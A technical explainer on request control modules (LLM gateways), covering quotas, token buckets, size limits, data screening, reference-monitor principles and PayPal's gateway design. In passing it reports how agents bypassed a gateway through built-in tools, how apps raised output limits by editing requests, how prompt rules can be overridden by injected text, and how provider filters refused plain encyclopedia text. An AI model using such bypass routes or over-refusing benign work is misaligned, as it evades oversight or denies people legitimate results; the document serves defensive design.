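# Request control modules for language models: rate limits, size limits and sensitive-data screening

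## What a request control module does and which harms it addresses

A request control module is software that all requests to a language model, and all responses from it, must pass through. It can block, delay or change them. Organisations install one to limit each caller's usage and the amount of data transferred, and to find personal or confidential data before it reaches someone who should not have it.

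"Request control module" is not a standard name. Vendors mostly sell these products as "LLM gateways" or "AI gateways" (LLM stands for large language model), and engineers also say "LLM proxy", a proxy being a program that relays traffic between two others. Akamai uses the name "Firewall for AI". FINOS's control framework for the finance industry covers much the same ground in an entry called *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*. "Guardrail" usually means a single check inside one of these products. The most common form of request control module is a gateway, meaning a proxy between applications and language models, and most of the published evidence is about gateways.

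### The path of a request

Suppose a bank employee attaches a customer's complaint letter to a request and asks an assistant to summarise it. The application assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions, the employee's question, earlier turns of the conversation and the text of the letter. The request's payload is all the content it carries, including attachments.

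Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers usually bill by the token, at different rates for input and output. At an illustrative $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 4.5 cents. That is trivial for one summary, but an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, may make two hundred such calls in an afternoon, costing $9.

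The application sends an API key with the payload, a secret string that identifies the account the provider should charge. Anyone who holds the key can spend the account's money. To use a module, the application sends its requests to the module's address instead of the provider's, and little else in its code has to change. The sample request in LiteLLM's *Sensitive Data Routing (Built-in Guardrail)*, part of the documentation for a widely used proxy, is an ordinary web request to the proxy with a key in its header.

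*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that handles requests to language models at the payments company PayPal. As of September 2026, it served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. Callers present an internal credential and never hold a provider's key. The gateway waits for the whole request body because the model's name is in it. Then it authenticates the caller, looks up the model, checks that the caller may use it, obtains the provider's credential, applies rate and spending rules, and rewrites the request in the provider's format. When the data's sensitivity requires it, the gateway also searches the prompt for personal and payment data before anything leaves PayPal.

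Responses are harder to control than requests. Providers usually stream a response in small chunks, sometimes thousands of them, so that the user can start reading while the model is still writing. Holding the chunks for inspection makes the user wait, but a module canntake back a chunk once it has forwarded it. PayPal's gateway forwards chunks immediately by default. It translates each chunk and counts the tokens, then calculates the cost of the request at the end of the stream and adds it to the caller's total. A caller just under a spending limit can therefore exceed it by the cost of any requests still in progress. API7's *Traffic Controls*, the documentation of another gateway, describes the same order: the gateway applies limits on the number of requests before the call and accounts for token usage afterward.

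A request control module can be fast. In a benchmark of the core request path against a simulated provider, Sasidharan and colleagues measured a median delay of 4 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 11 milliseconds.

### Two kinds of owner

A company that sends prompts to outside providers puts the module between its own applications and the internet to avoid losing data and money. Sasidharan and colleagues report that before PayPal had a gateway, long-lived provider keys multiplied across applications, often with no reliable way to link a call to the person who authorised it, and costs built up separately for each key and vendor. Some companies leave the job to an intermediary. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to model providers, can scan each request for items such as email addresses and card numbers, then redact them or reject the request. This keeps the data from the provider,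 but the intermediary has already received it.

A provider that serves a model has other worries: customers who abuse the service, floods of traffic, and theft of the model itself. Its module sits in front of the model or inside the software that runs it. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes one built into the serving software that uses readings from inside the model to check each response before releasing it. When the researchers removed readings that the check needed, for 416 requests, the module failed closed every time, meaning that it released only a fixed refusal because it could not complete the check.

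Customers notice a provider's module mainly through unexplained errors. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), an experiment on how models' errors compound, unintentionally triggered refusals with plain encyclopedia text. Two of six providers refused parts of it. Z.ai rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 documents, about 126,000 tokens, and its error message did not point to a particular passage. Moonshot refused seven of eight such runs. The researchers needed 105 further calls to trace Moonshot's refusals to individual passages.

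Many requests therefore pass through two modules with different owners and rules. The company cannot configure or inspect the provider's module, and it would be unwise to rely on that module for protection. A provider cannot know which customer names a bank considers confidential. It also has less reason than the bank to stop a runaway program, because it can bill for every call.

### The harms and the controls that answer them

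The usual checklist of harms comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications to August 3, 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, gives the order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain
5. data and model poisoning
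6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

OWASP's ranking draws on incident records for the first time, as well as a vote among practitioners. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight.

A request control module bears most directly on sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption. The first means that a system built on a language model exposes confidential, regulated or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. It kept second place, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* practitioners' opinion of it closely matches the record of incidents. Unbounded consumption, up from tenth place in 2025, means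 that an application lets callers run a model excessively and without control. An attacker can use that freedom to take the service down, run up costs or clone the model. Because the category is so broad, it helps to split it by harm:

| Harm | Main control | What the control measures |
|---|---|---|
| An agent stuck in a loop, or a thief with a stolen key | Quota | Requests, tokens or money per caller in a period |
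| An oversized input that exhausts the server | Size limit | Tokens or bytes in one request |
| Copying a model's behaviour through its answers | Quota and response size limit | Output per caller over days or weeks |
| Copying model weights or a database out of the network | Egress limit | Total bytes leaving in a period |
| Personal or confidential data in a prompt or response | Screening | The content itself |

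A quota applies equally to a thief and the key's owner, so it limits the loss from a stolen key but does not prevent it. If a key with a $50 daily limit is stolen on Friday night and nobody notices until Monday, the loss is about $100. The protection also depends on what the quota counts. *MCP Guardian* (2025), a design for a control layer between agents and the tools they use, gives the example of a limit of five requests a minute, which stops an agent in a tight loop. The same limit on requests to a model still allows 7,200 a day. At the illustrative prices above, those cost $324 if they are ordinary requests, or more than $2,700 if each one has 126,000 tokens of input. According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP edition treats a limit on request counts alone as insufficient and calls for spending caps and controls that take account of tokens.

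Bulk copying takes two forms. Someone who wants a model's abilities can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Each request looks normal and only the volume reveals the copying, so quotas and size limits slow it without preventing it. Someone who wants the model itself must move its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and a large model's weights fill very large files. An egress limit targets this second form by capping the total data that may leave a network or server in a given period. It has to be applied wherever data can leave, because a thief with access to the server can take the weights without sending the model a request. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the previous edition's entry, recommends fifteen mitigations, including input size limits, quotas and restrictions on the model's network access, but no cap on total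 outbound data.

Preventing disclosure of sensitive data requires a control that inspects the text. When the module finds sensitive data, it can block the request, mask the data, or replace it with a placeholder and restore the original in the response. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises masking sensitive fields before data goes to the model, checking outputs for personal data and credentials, and protecting the logs, which can also leak data. Both requests and responses need screening. OWASP's *LLM06*, from an earlier edition, describes the exchange between user and application as a "two-way trust boundary" because neither what the user sends nor what the model returns can be trusted.

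Most of the other categories must be addressed outside the request control module. Excessive agency, for instance, concerns what an agent's tools let it do, and PayPal controls access to tools through a separate platform.

### The reference monitor

All these controls work only on traffic that reaches them. Computer security has had a model for such a checkpoint since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but had no secure way to do this. Defences of the time kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs.

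The report's solution was the reference monitor, which checks every "reference" (any attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program) against a list of what that user or program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions in the cells. In a request control module, the rows would be callers and the columns would be models, with quotas alongside the permissions.

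Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts the idea into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a check that an attacker can alter.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

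The report then applied them to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself was counted as the mechanism, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken in several times already, so it did not resist tampering.

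Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement the name engineers now use, complete mediation. It means the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If forty developers share a key, the module can't apply individual limits. They also concluded that designers should be suspicious of shortcuts that remember the result of an earlier check. If a module stores "this key is valid" for an hour, a dismissed employee may keep access for up to that long.

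A request control module is mandatory if it provides complete mediation, meaning that callers cannot switch the check off, route around it or perform it themselves. Limits set in the caller's own software don't meet this standard because the caller can change them. *LM-Scout* (2025), a security analysis of Android apps, found thirteen that stated a maximum response length in each request to the model, and raised the limit in all thirteen by editing the request. A mandatory module therefore runs on machines that callers do not control, while network rules and withheld provider keys prevent callers from reaching the model without going through it. Even a well-built gateway can have optional parts. At PayPal, an application adopts data screening through a use-specific configuration and an enforcement flag on the request. If the application itself sets that flag, screening is mandatory only if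 a check that the application cannot avoid rejects requests without it.

To be tamper-proof, a request control module has to run its checks outside the model rather than rely on rules written into the model's instructions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats AI agents as a kind of operating system, points out that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, so that text can override the rule.

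The demand for complete testing is the hardest to meet, and some controls meet it better than others. Quotas and size limits each compare two numbers, so a careful team can test them thoroughly. Screening is harder to test because it has to judge what text means. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same distinction. It says that a reference monitor can check structured messages with certainty, by their types, fields and permissions, but can enforce rules on natural language only probabilistically. Sasidharan and colleagues likewise say that PayPal's screening "reduces exposure" but does not guarantee that no sensitive value gets out. A request control module can come close to being a reference monitor for who calls which model, how often and with how much data, but it can only filter what the text says, with some rate of error.

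Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise mechanisms that all users share and depend on, because a mistake in one harms everyone and because it has to satisfy every user. This is also an argument against a company-wide module. If the module fails closed, meaning that it blocks requests when it breaks, it can halt all work with language models. PayPal accepts that risk for access control and data protection, but lets traffic continue when measurement fails. It starts new budgets in shadow mode, in which the gateway records what a rule would have blocked but blocks nothing, so that one faulty rule does not cut off the whole organisation.

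## Routing every request and response through the module

To make a module mandatory, an organization needs a network rule that blocks direct connections to providers, provider keys that exist only inside the module, and internal credentials that work only with the module. Each measure covers a gap in the others. The network rule does not apply to a developer working from home, who could bypass the module with a company provider key if keys were available outside it. Restricting company keys does not stop a developer at the office from using a paid personal account, but the network rule blocks that connection.

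### Closing the direct routes

The safest network rule blocks all outbound connections except approved ones, and allows only the module to connect to model providers. Blocking a list of known addresses is less safe because new providers keep appearing and intermediaries such as OpenRouter offer the same models at other addresses.

Installing a gateway does not by itself route requests through it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that authorises AI agents' actions, and reports tests with two programs that run such agents. Both programs still had their own built-in tools for running commands, handling files and browsing the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a request to check. Kodathala proposes disabling the overlapping tools, locking down the agent's outbound network access, and keeping secrets in a broker that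 grants access only after the gateway has approved the call.

PayPal's gateway obtains a provider credential for each request. The credential may be the individual user's, the gateway's own cloud identity, or a short-lived one limited to a single application, depending on the provider and the caller. The gateway reads secrets from a managed store at runtime, so none are stored in code or configuration files. Because it can obtain credentials for every provider, the gateway is a valuable target for attackers.

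Sasidharan and colleagues describe three ways for callers to identify themselves to the gateway. A developer uses a personal credential tied to a corporate identity, and a business application uses a credential tied to its registration. An internal platform acting for a signed-in user exchanges proof of the user's sign-in for a signed pass. The pass names the user and the platform, and expires no later than the sign-in. The platform cannot choose which user the pass names, so it cannot attribute its usage to someone else.

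A company with applications already in production should block the direct routes last. PayPal had hundreds of such applications and didn't require changes to any of them. It put the new proxy in front of its existing service, then moved authentication, credentials, spending rules and other functions to the proxy one at a time, while measuring how much traffic used the new path. A company whose applications still call providers directly has more to do. It can log those connections first, then have the application owners switch to the module, and then block direct calls.

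### Voice calls, batch jobs, tool calls and self-hosted models

Some traffic, such as voice calls, runs over a WebSocket, which stays open while both sides send data instead of carrying one request and one response. PayPal's gateway supports more than 2,000 calls at once, some as long as 30 minutes. It forwards each piece of audio as it arrives without holding it for inspection, sets no time limit on the request, and closes idle connections. The check at the start of a call may therefore be the only one. If an administrator withdraws someone's access during a call, a module that does not recheck open connections will let the call continue.

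In a batch job, an application uploads a file of requests and the provider processes them over the following hours. Sasidharan and colleagues do not discuss this case. A module that inspects only live requests would treat the job as one upload and one download, although the file might contain thousands of prompts. The module has to open the file, apply its rules to every entry, and relay the results to the application. If it cannot, it should block the addresses that providers use for batch jobs.

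Tool calls are harder to cover because the application carries them out over a different connection. For example, a model's response may include an instruction to query a database. That instruction passes through the module, and the result usually does too, as part of the next request, but the query itself does not. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes a second gateway for these connections. MCP is a common standard for linking agents to tools, and in this design every MCP message passes through the gateway, so users cannot connect to unapproved tool servers. PayPal is working on routing tool calls through the same entry point as model calls.

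A company that runs a self-hosted model, meaning one on its own machines, has no outside provider's key to withhold. The network rule has to apply to incoming connections instead, and the model's server should accept them only from the module. PayPal serves its self-hosted models this way, behind the same gateway as the commercial ones, and callers do not need to know where a model runs.

Many self-hosted servers have no such protection. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine by default. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that changing one setting opens it to the internet. Anyone who finds the server can then use it, because Ollama's local interface requires no login.

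### How many models are reachable with no gate

Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where programs can reach an AI service) exposed on the internet in September 2026. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a credential before the server responds. Some of the remaining 36,000 or so may have another kind of login, so that figure is an upper limit on how many would accept requests from anyone.

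Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports a more direct test, in which the security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 exposed Ollama servers. About 31% answered. Intruder found the servers partly through telltale addresses, such as those beginning "ai." or "llm.", so the sample is not representative of the whole internet. Across all the servers, 518 of the models were wrappers around well-known commercial ones. A company that keeps its provider keys secret can therefore still let strangers use its account through a forgotten server.

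Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely with the method. SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys saw 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. A scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. More than half, 4,209, showed signs of outside access, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 1,817 servers, for example, the model list included models from a bare internet address. Censys also found that exposed AI-related infrastructure grew 63% in nine months, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026).

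Strangers find an open server quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and the decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. Roughly three quarters of the requests only checked what was on the servers, such as which models and versions were available.

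Installing a gateway does not help if the gateway is also open. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default administrator key or required no authentication.

### Where to put the module

A builder can put the checks in the application, in a separate proxy, at the edge of the company's network, or in the provider's own front end. Their location determines how easily a caller can bypass them and how much data the checks can inspect.

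| Placement | How a caller gets around it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Library inside the application | Leave it out, switch it off or call the provider directly | Whatever the application passes to it, including data that never enters the prompt |
| Separate proxy | Find another network route and another key | Full text in both directions, for every caller that uses it |
| Network edge | Connect from outside the company's network | Destination, size and timing; text only if it decrypts the traffic |
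| Provider's front end | Use another provider or a self-hosted model | Full text and the customer's account, but often not the individual employee |

A library is the easiest option to add, but also the easiest to bypass. It suits checks that need information from the application, such as whether a user may open a particular customer's file. But it runs in the same process as the code it is supposed to control. Kodathala argues that an attacker who compromises an agent's process also compromises any permission system inside it.

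The separate proxy has access to far more data than normal network equipment does. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the caller's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which opens a second one to the provider. Between the two connections, the proxy holds every prompt, tool call and response as readable text. Screening depends on this access, but a dishonest operator could use it to copy passwords or alter a command on its way to a developer's computer.

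Xie and colleagues propose handling the text inside an enclave, a protected region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. The rest of the proxy receives only information such as the account, the model and the number of tokens. The proxy can enforce a quota with this information, but any screening would also have to run inside the enclave.

Equipment at the network edge is similarly limited if it does not decrypt traffic. It can detect the length and timing of messages and the server's name and address. This is enough to block a provider or cap outbound volume, but not to detect a customer's name in a message. Equipment that decrypts the traffic acts as a proxy and needs the same care.

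A module at the provider's front end is the only one that users of that provider cannot bypass. SentinelLABS notes that commercial providers have rate limits, abuse detection and dedicated fraud teams, which the exposed Ollama servers lack. However, each provider's controls serve its own purposes and cover only its own models.

For a company that buys access to several providers, the proxy is the best place for the main controls, provided a rule at the network edge forces traffic through it. Libraries can add checks that need an application's own data, as long as nothing depends on them alone.

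### How PayPal's gateway divides the work

PayPal built its gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and divided the work by whether a task has to wait for outside data. A separate program, the control service, decides whether to allow each request. It gathers the caller's identity, their place in the organisation, their spending so far and a provider credential, then applies the rules. A small filter inside the proxy converts responses from one provider's format to another, because this needs no outside data but has to happen for every chunk of a response.

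The division matters most for streamed responses. If the proxy had to call a separate service for every chunk, a 2,000-chunk response would require 2,000 calls. In PayPal's default design, the proxy normally waits for the control service only when the request's headers arrive, when its body arrives, and when the response ends.

Each request to the standard interface passes through five stages in a fixed order:

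1. The control service authenticates the caller, applies the rules and rewrites the request.
2. A metrics service receives a copy of the traffic. It comes second so that it records the request as the control service approved it.
3. The translation filter converts the request to the provider's format, and later converts the response back.
4. A small filter restores the header that states the body's length, which translation may have changed. Some providers reject requests without it.
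5. The router sends the request to the provider.

The control service authenticates the caller before it looks up the model, and returns the same "not found" error whether the model does not exist or the caller may not use it. An employee therefore cannot discover an unreleased model by guessing names. The service also gathers the facts for each policy decision and passes them to a policy engine, which returns a decision but changes nothing. The service then acts on that decision. Separating these steps lets engineers test a rule on invented facts without sending any traffic.

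### Why the gateway holds the request body

A web request arrives as headers followed by a body. An ordinary proxy can choose a destination from the headers and the requested address, and start forwarding the body before all of it has arrived. A gateway for language models has to wait for the model's name, which may come after a long conversation in the body. It needs the name to choose a provider, check that the caller may use the model, attach the right credential and estimate the request's cost.

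Once PayPal's gateway has the whole request body in memory, the control service makes its decision, rewrites the request's address and has Envoy select the route again.

Even if callers repeated the model's name in a header, the gateway would still have to read the body to check that the names match, because a caller could name a cheap model in the header and an expensive one in the body.

Holding the body this way, called buffering, uses memory and adds a short wait. If 500 callers each send 10 megabytes at once, the gateway has to hold 5 gigabytes. PayPal limits the body size for this path.

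### What happens when part of the module fails

Sasidharan and colleagues asked of every component what should happen to a request if that component broke. Their answers are:

| Failure | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The control service is unavailable | Rejects the request |
| An access rule produces an error | Denies the request |
| A spending rule produces an error | Denies the request if the rule is in force; only logs the error in shadow mode |
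| A data-protection check cannot finish | Does not send the request |
| The model list or policy is invalid at startup | Refuses to start |
| A policy update fails to load | Keeps the last version that worked |
| The metrics service is unavailable | Lets traffic continue |
| The caller disconnects during a response | Still writes a usage record |

The gateway fails closed on access and data protection, so it rejects requests when those checks cannot run. Sasidharan and colleagues argue that a rule that silently lapses during an outage is not really a rule. A caller can also retry a rejected request, but nobody can recall a card number once a provider has received it. Failing open would also give attackers a reason to overload the checks.

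When the metrics service fails, PayPal loses some graphs, which does not justify stopping its work. It can safely fail open here because the control service updates the spending counters itself, so budgets do not depend on the metrics service. If a module kept its only spending record in the telemetry system, failing open would let usage go uncounted whenever that system failed.

A module that fails open, letting requests through when it breaks, can still lose records that the company needs. PayPal's control service originally sent usage events through an in-memory queue. Events disappeared without warning when the queue filled, the program shut down, or a caller disconnected early. PayPal moved the record to the access log of its proxy, Envoy, which logs even interrupted and rejected requests. A hard crash can still lose a few seconds of entries.

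Keeping the last working policy lets work continue under tested rules, but a new restriction has no effect until the update loads. The gateway's management interface shows the saved and enforced versions separately, so administrators can tell when a change is live.

Grafana's *Set up guards* documents a product with the opposite default. The application's own code calls a guard service before each model call, and the guard can allow the request, deny it or return a redacted copy. Guards are off until a developer enables them in the application's settings. The application then waits up to five seconds for the guard's answer. If the guard request fails, the application sends the prompt to the model anyway, so an overloaded guard can delay a prompt by five seconds without checking it. Developers can change this setting to fail closed.

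Grafana made the opposite choice for its own storage. An optional feature redacts records before Grafana saves them, and if the feature has no redaction rules to apply, Grafana does not save the record. During an outage, a customer's card number could therefore reach the model provider but not Grafana's own database. Failing open is a reasonable default for a monitoring product, because few customers would let their monitoring take down their applications, but it is a poor default for a control that an organisation relies on to stop data from leaving.

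### The availability objection

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists a single point of failure, added delay and added complexity as drawbacks of a central gateway.

The module's effect on availability depends on how reliable it is compared with the providers behind it. A provider that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A module with the same reliability and independent failures would roughly double that downtime, while one with 99.999% availability would add about five minutes. PayPal reports 99.999% for its gateway, by an internal measure called "availability to business".

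PayPal runs its gateway in several regions, and each update adds a new copy of the proxy before removing an old one. For voice calls, a copy that is about to shut down stops accepting new connections and waits up to an hour for existing calls to finish. PayPal has updated the gateway more than ten times during live voice traffic without dropping a call.

A module can also improve availability by switching to another provider when one fails. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of such switching, warns that retries which work well against a large main provider can overwhelm a backup with a low rate limit. If 1,000 requests fail over to a backup that accepts 200 a minute, and each rejected request is immediately retried three times, the backup receives more than 3,000 attempts. PayPal's gateway retries automatically only once, and only when the connection fails or the provider reports that its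 service is unavailable. It returns other errors to the caller.

The objection is strong when the module runs as a single copy on one machine. A company with this setup should make the module reliable before requiring staff to use it, because people who lose access for a day will look for a way around it.

### How much delay the module adds

Sasidharan and colleagues measured the delay with a program that simulated 1,000 and then 2,000 users, each pausing for half a second to a second between requests. Each load ran for five minutes, with a different payload in every request. The requests went to a simulated provider that always took 110 milliseconds to reply. They ran the test on two copies of the gateway and again on four, each with four virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. They measured the time from the start of the caller's request to the start of the provider's response, and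 subtracted the provider's own time.

The median delay of 4 milliseconds and 99th percentile of 11 come from the run with two copies and 2,257 requests a second. Neither halving the load nor running four copies changed these figures, apart from a millisecond at the upper percentiles. This suggests that the delay came from processing each request rather than from queuing. None of the roughly 677,000 requests in the heaviest two-copy run failed. The busiest single workload at PayPal peaks at 60,000 requests a minute, or 1,000 a second, well within the tested range. The researchers did not look for the load at which the gateway's performance would start to degrade.

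Xie and colleagues measured a similar delay, about 6 milliseconds, for their enclave-based proxy. A model often takes seconds to answer, so a person would not notice either delay. PayPal's median delay would add less than a second in total even for an agent that makes 200 calls.

PayPal's test stopped timing when the provider's response began, so the result excludes translating the response and counting its tokens, which a real module has to do. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested a different gateway, which verifies the route that each request takes. Its added delay over a plain gateway, at the 95th percentile, rose from 0.336 milliseconds for a response of 1 chunk to 2.101 milliseconds for one of 128. Its checks differ from PayPal's, so the figures do not apply to PayPal's gateway, but they show that the added delay can grow with the length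 of the response.

The test also covered only the core path, without optional policies such as data screening. Using a model to judge the text can take much longer than everything else in the gateway. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call to its checking model and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 milliseconds, excluding network time. A single accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, handled up to 50 requests a second. At that rate, checking all 2,257 requests a second would take about 45 accelerators, while PayPal's core path needed eight virtual processors.

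*Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's benchmark of its own product, gives a median latency of 53 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 571. A quick first stage handles about nine in ten requests, and the rest need a second analysis. The mean is 104 milliseconds, so an agent making 200 calls would wait about 21 seconds.

Finally, all the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service could authenticate them from memory. In production, some callers will need a fresh check that may involve another system, and the test did not measure that slower path. Anyone repeating the test should give each simulated user a separate credential, turn on the screening they intend to use, and measure the time until the last chunk arrives.

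## Setting quotas on requests, tokens and spending

Quotas are harder to set for language models than for ordinary web services because requests vary greatly in size and nobody knows how long a response will be until the model finishes it.

### What to count

At the earlier illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 50 input tokens and 20 output tokens costs 0.045 cents. One with 400,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $1.35, or 3,000 times as much. A limit of 60 requests a minute would let a caller spend about 3 cents a minute on requests of the first size or $81 a minute on requests of the second.

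*Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a request throttle against a simulated provider that accepted up to 60 requests and 12,000 tokens a second. Each prompt had 400 tokens, so the token limit allowed only about 30 requests a second, and a throttle set at 60 never took effect. The provider refused 41.1% of calls with the throttle and 41.3% without it.

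| Unit | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Stopping tight loops and floods | The size of each request |
| Input tokens | Limiting long prompts before the call | The length of the answer |
| Output tokens | Limiting the most expensive text, and bulk copying of answers | Long prompts with short answers |
| Concurrent requests | Protecting the memory of a self-hosted server | Expensive requests sent one after another |
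| Money | Capping losses across models with different prices | Floods of cheap requests |

Tokens also differ in how much work they require. A server can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate output one token at a time, so output takes longer. For some models on Amazon's Bedrock service, each output token uses 5, 10 or 15 tokens of quota, according to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*. Repeated text requires less work because the provider can cache its earlier processing. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that cached input does not count towards its default limits, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of its input in the cache can send 10 million. A module that counted every token equally would refuse traffic that the provider would accept.

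Concurrency matters most on a company's own servers. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* that a server needs working memory for every active request, from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes per token. At 100 kilobytes per token, a 100,000-token conversation occupies 10 gigabytes while the request runs. A limit on tokens per minute does not control how many such conversations run at once.

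Most modules need several limits and should refuse a request that would exceed any of them. For a company that buys from providers, spending and token limits matter most, and a request limit is a simple backup.

### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

A fixed window counts a caller's requests in each clock minute and refuses any beyond the limit. It is simple, but it allows bursts above the limit around the boundary between minutes. With a limit of 60 a minute, a caller can send 60 requests at 12:00:59 and 60 more at 12:01:00, and the module will admit all 120.

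A sliding window avoids this by looking back 60 seconds from each new request. The exact version stores the time of every admitted request, deletes those older than a minute and counts the rest. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, estimates 8 bytes for each stored time. For a million callers with a limit of 100 requests each, that comes to 800 megabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for fixed windows. To limit tokens, the module would also have to store the size of each request.

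Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes an approximation that needs only the counts for the current and previous minutes. Suppose a caller made 40 requests in the previous minute and 15 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate for those 60 seconds is 40 × 0.75 + 15 = 45 requests. The estimate can be wrong if the caller didn't spread the previous minute's requests evenly.

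A token bucket holds an allowance that refills at a steady rate r, up to a capacity B. One unit of allowance can stand for a request, a text token or a fraction of a cent. When a request arrives t seconds after the last update, the module first refills the bucket:

balance = min(B, balance + r × t)

If the balance covers the request's cost, the module subtracts the cost and admits the request. Otherwise it refuses the request and subtracts nothing.

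In any period of T seconds, the bucket admits at most B + rT units, because it holds at most B at the start and gains at most rT during the period. With B = 60 and r = 1 request a second, a caller can send at most 62 requests in two seconds. The same caller can send 120 in a minute, so a token bucket does not strictly enforce a limit of 60 a minute. Lowering B to 10 reduces the one-minute maximum to 70, but then an honest caller who sends 20 requests at once has to retry some of them.

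A request that needs more than B can never pass, however long the caller waits, so the module should reject it with an error about its size instead of telling the caller to try again later.

Token buckets suit limits per second or minute because bursts and sustained use can be controlled separately, through the bucket size B and the refill rate r. Anthropic uses them for its own limits. Fixed calendar windows are usually better for spending limits because companies budget by the month. A user could spend one month's quota just before the reset and the next month's just after, but this does little harm.

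### Reserving output tokens and refunding the unused ones

The module must admit or reject a request before the length of the response is known. However, callers can set a maximum length, usually in a field called max_tokens. The module can deduct the prompt's tokens plus this maximum from the bucket before the call, then return the unused tokens when the response ends.

Suppose B is 30,000 tokens, r is 1,000 tokens a second and the bucket is full. A caller sends a 20,000-token prompt and allows up to 8,000 tokens of output, so the module takes 28,000 and leaves 2,000. The response ends 10 seconds later after only 1,000 tokens. By then the bucket has gained 10,000, and the module refunds the 7,000 unused tokens, which brings the balance to 19,000. An identical request needs 28,000, so the caller has to wait another 9 seconds. Without the refund, the balance would be 12,000 and the wait 16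 seconds.

Refunds can let callers slightly exceed the B + rT bound. If the bucket refills completely while a slow response is running, callers can use the full 30,000 and then the refund.

Kosorin and colleagues compared several ways of accounting for output tokens, using responses of random length. When their module deducted only an estimate based on the prompt, the provider refused 39.0% of calls. Correcting each estimate after the response reduced that to 6.0%, and reserving the maximum output reduced it to 3.6%. Reservation still used 94% of the provider's token limit when unused tokens were refunded, compared with 74% without refunds.

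Most of the improvement came from correcting the estimates afterwards. That may be enough for a rate limit, where overshooting leads to a few refused requests. Reservation is more useful for a spending limit, because the company cannot get back the money it overspends.

Providers have their own quota rules, and a module that doesn't account for them will admit requests that the provider then refuses. Bedrock's main endpoint reserves quota for the input plus the maximum output. In AWS's example, a request with 4,000 countable input tokens and a maximum output of 32,000 reserves 36,000 tokens. It eventually uses 9,000, because the model writes 1,000 tokens and each counts as five. If the caller lowers the maximum to 1,250, the reservation falls to 5,250, which is less than the 9,000 tokens eventually used because AWS applies the multiplier only to actual output.

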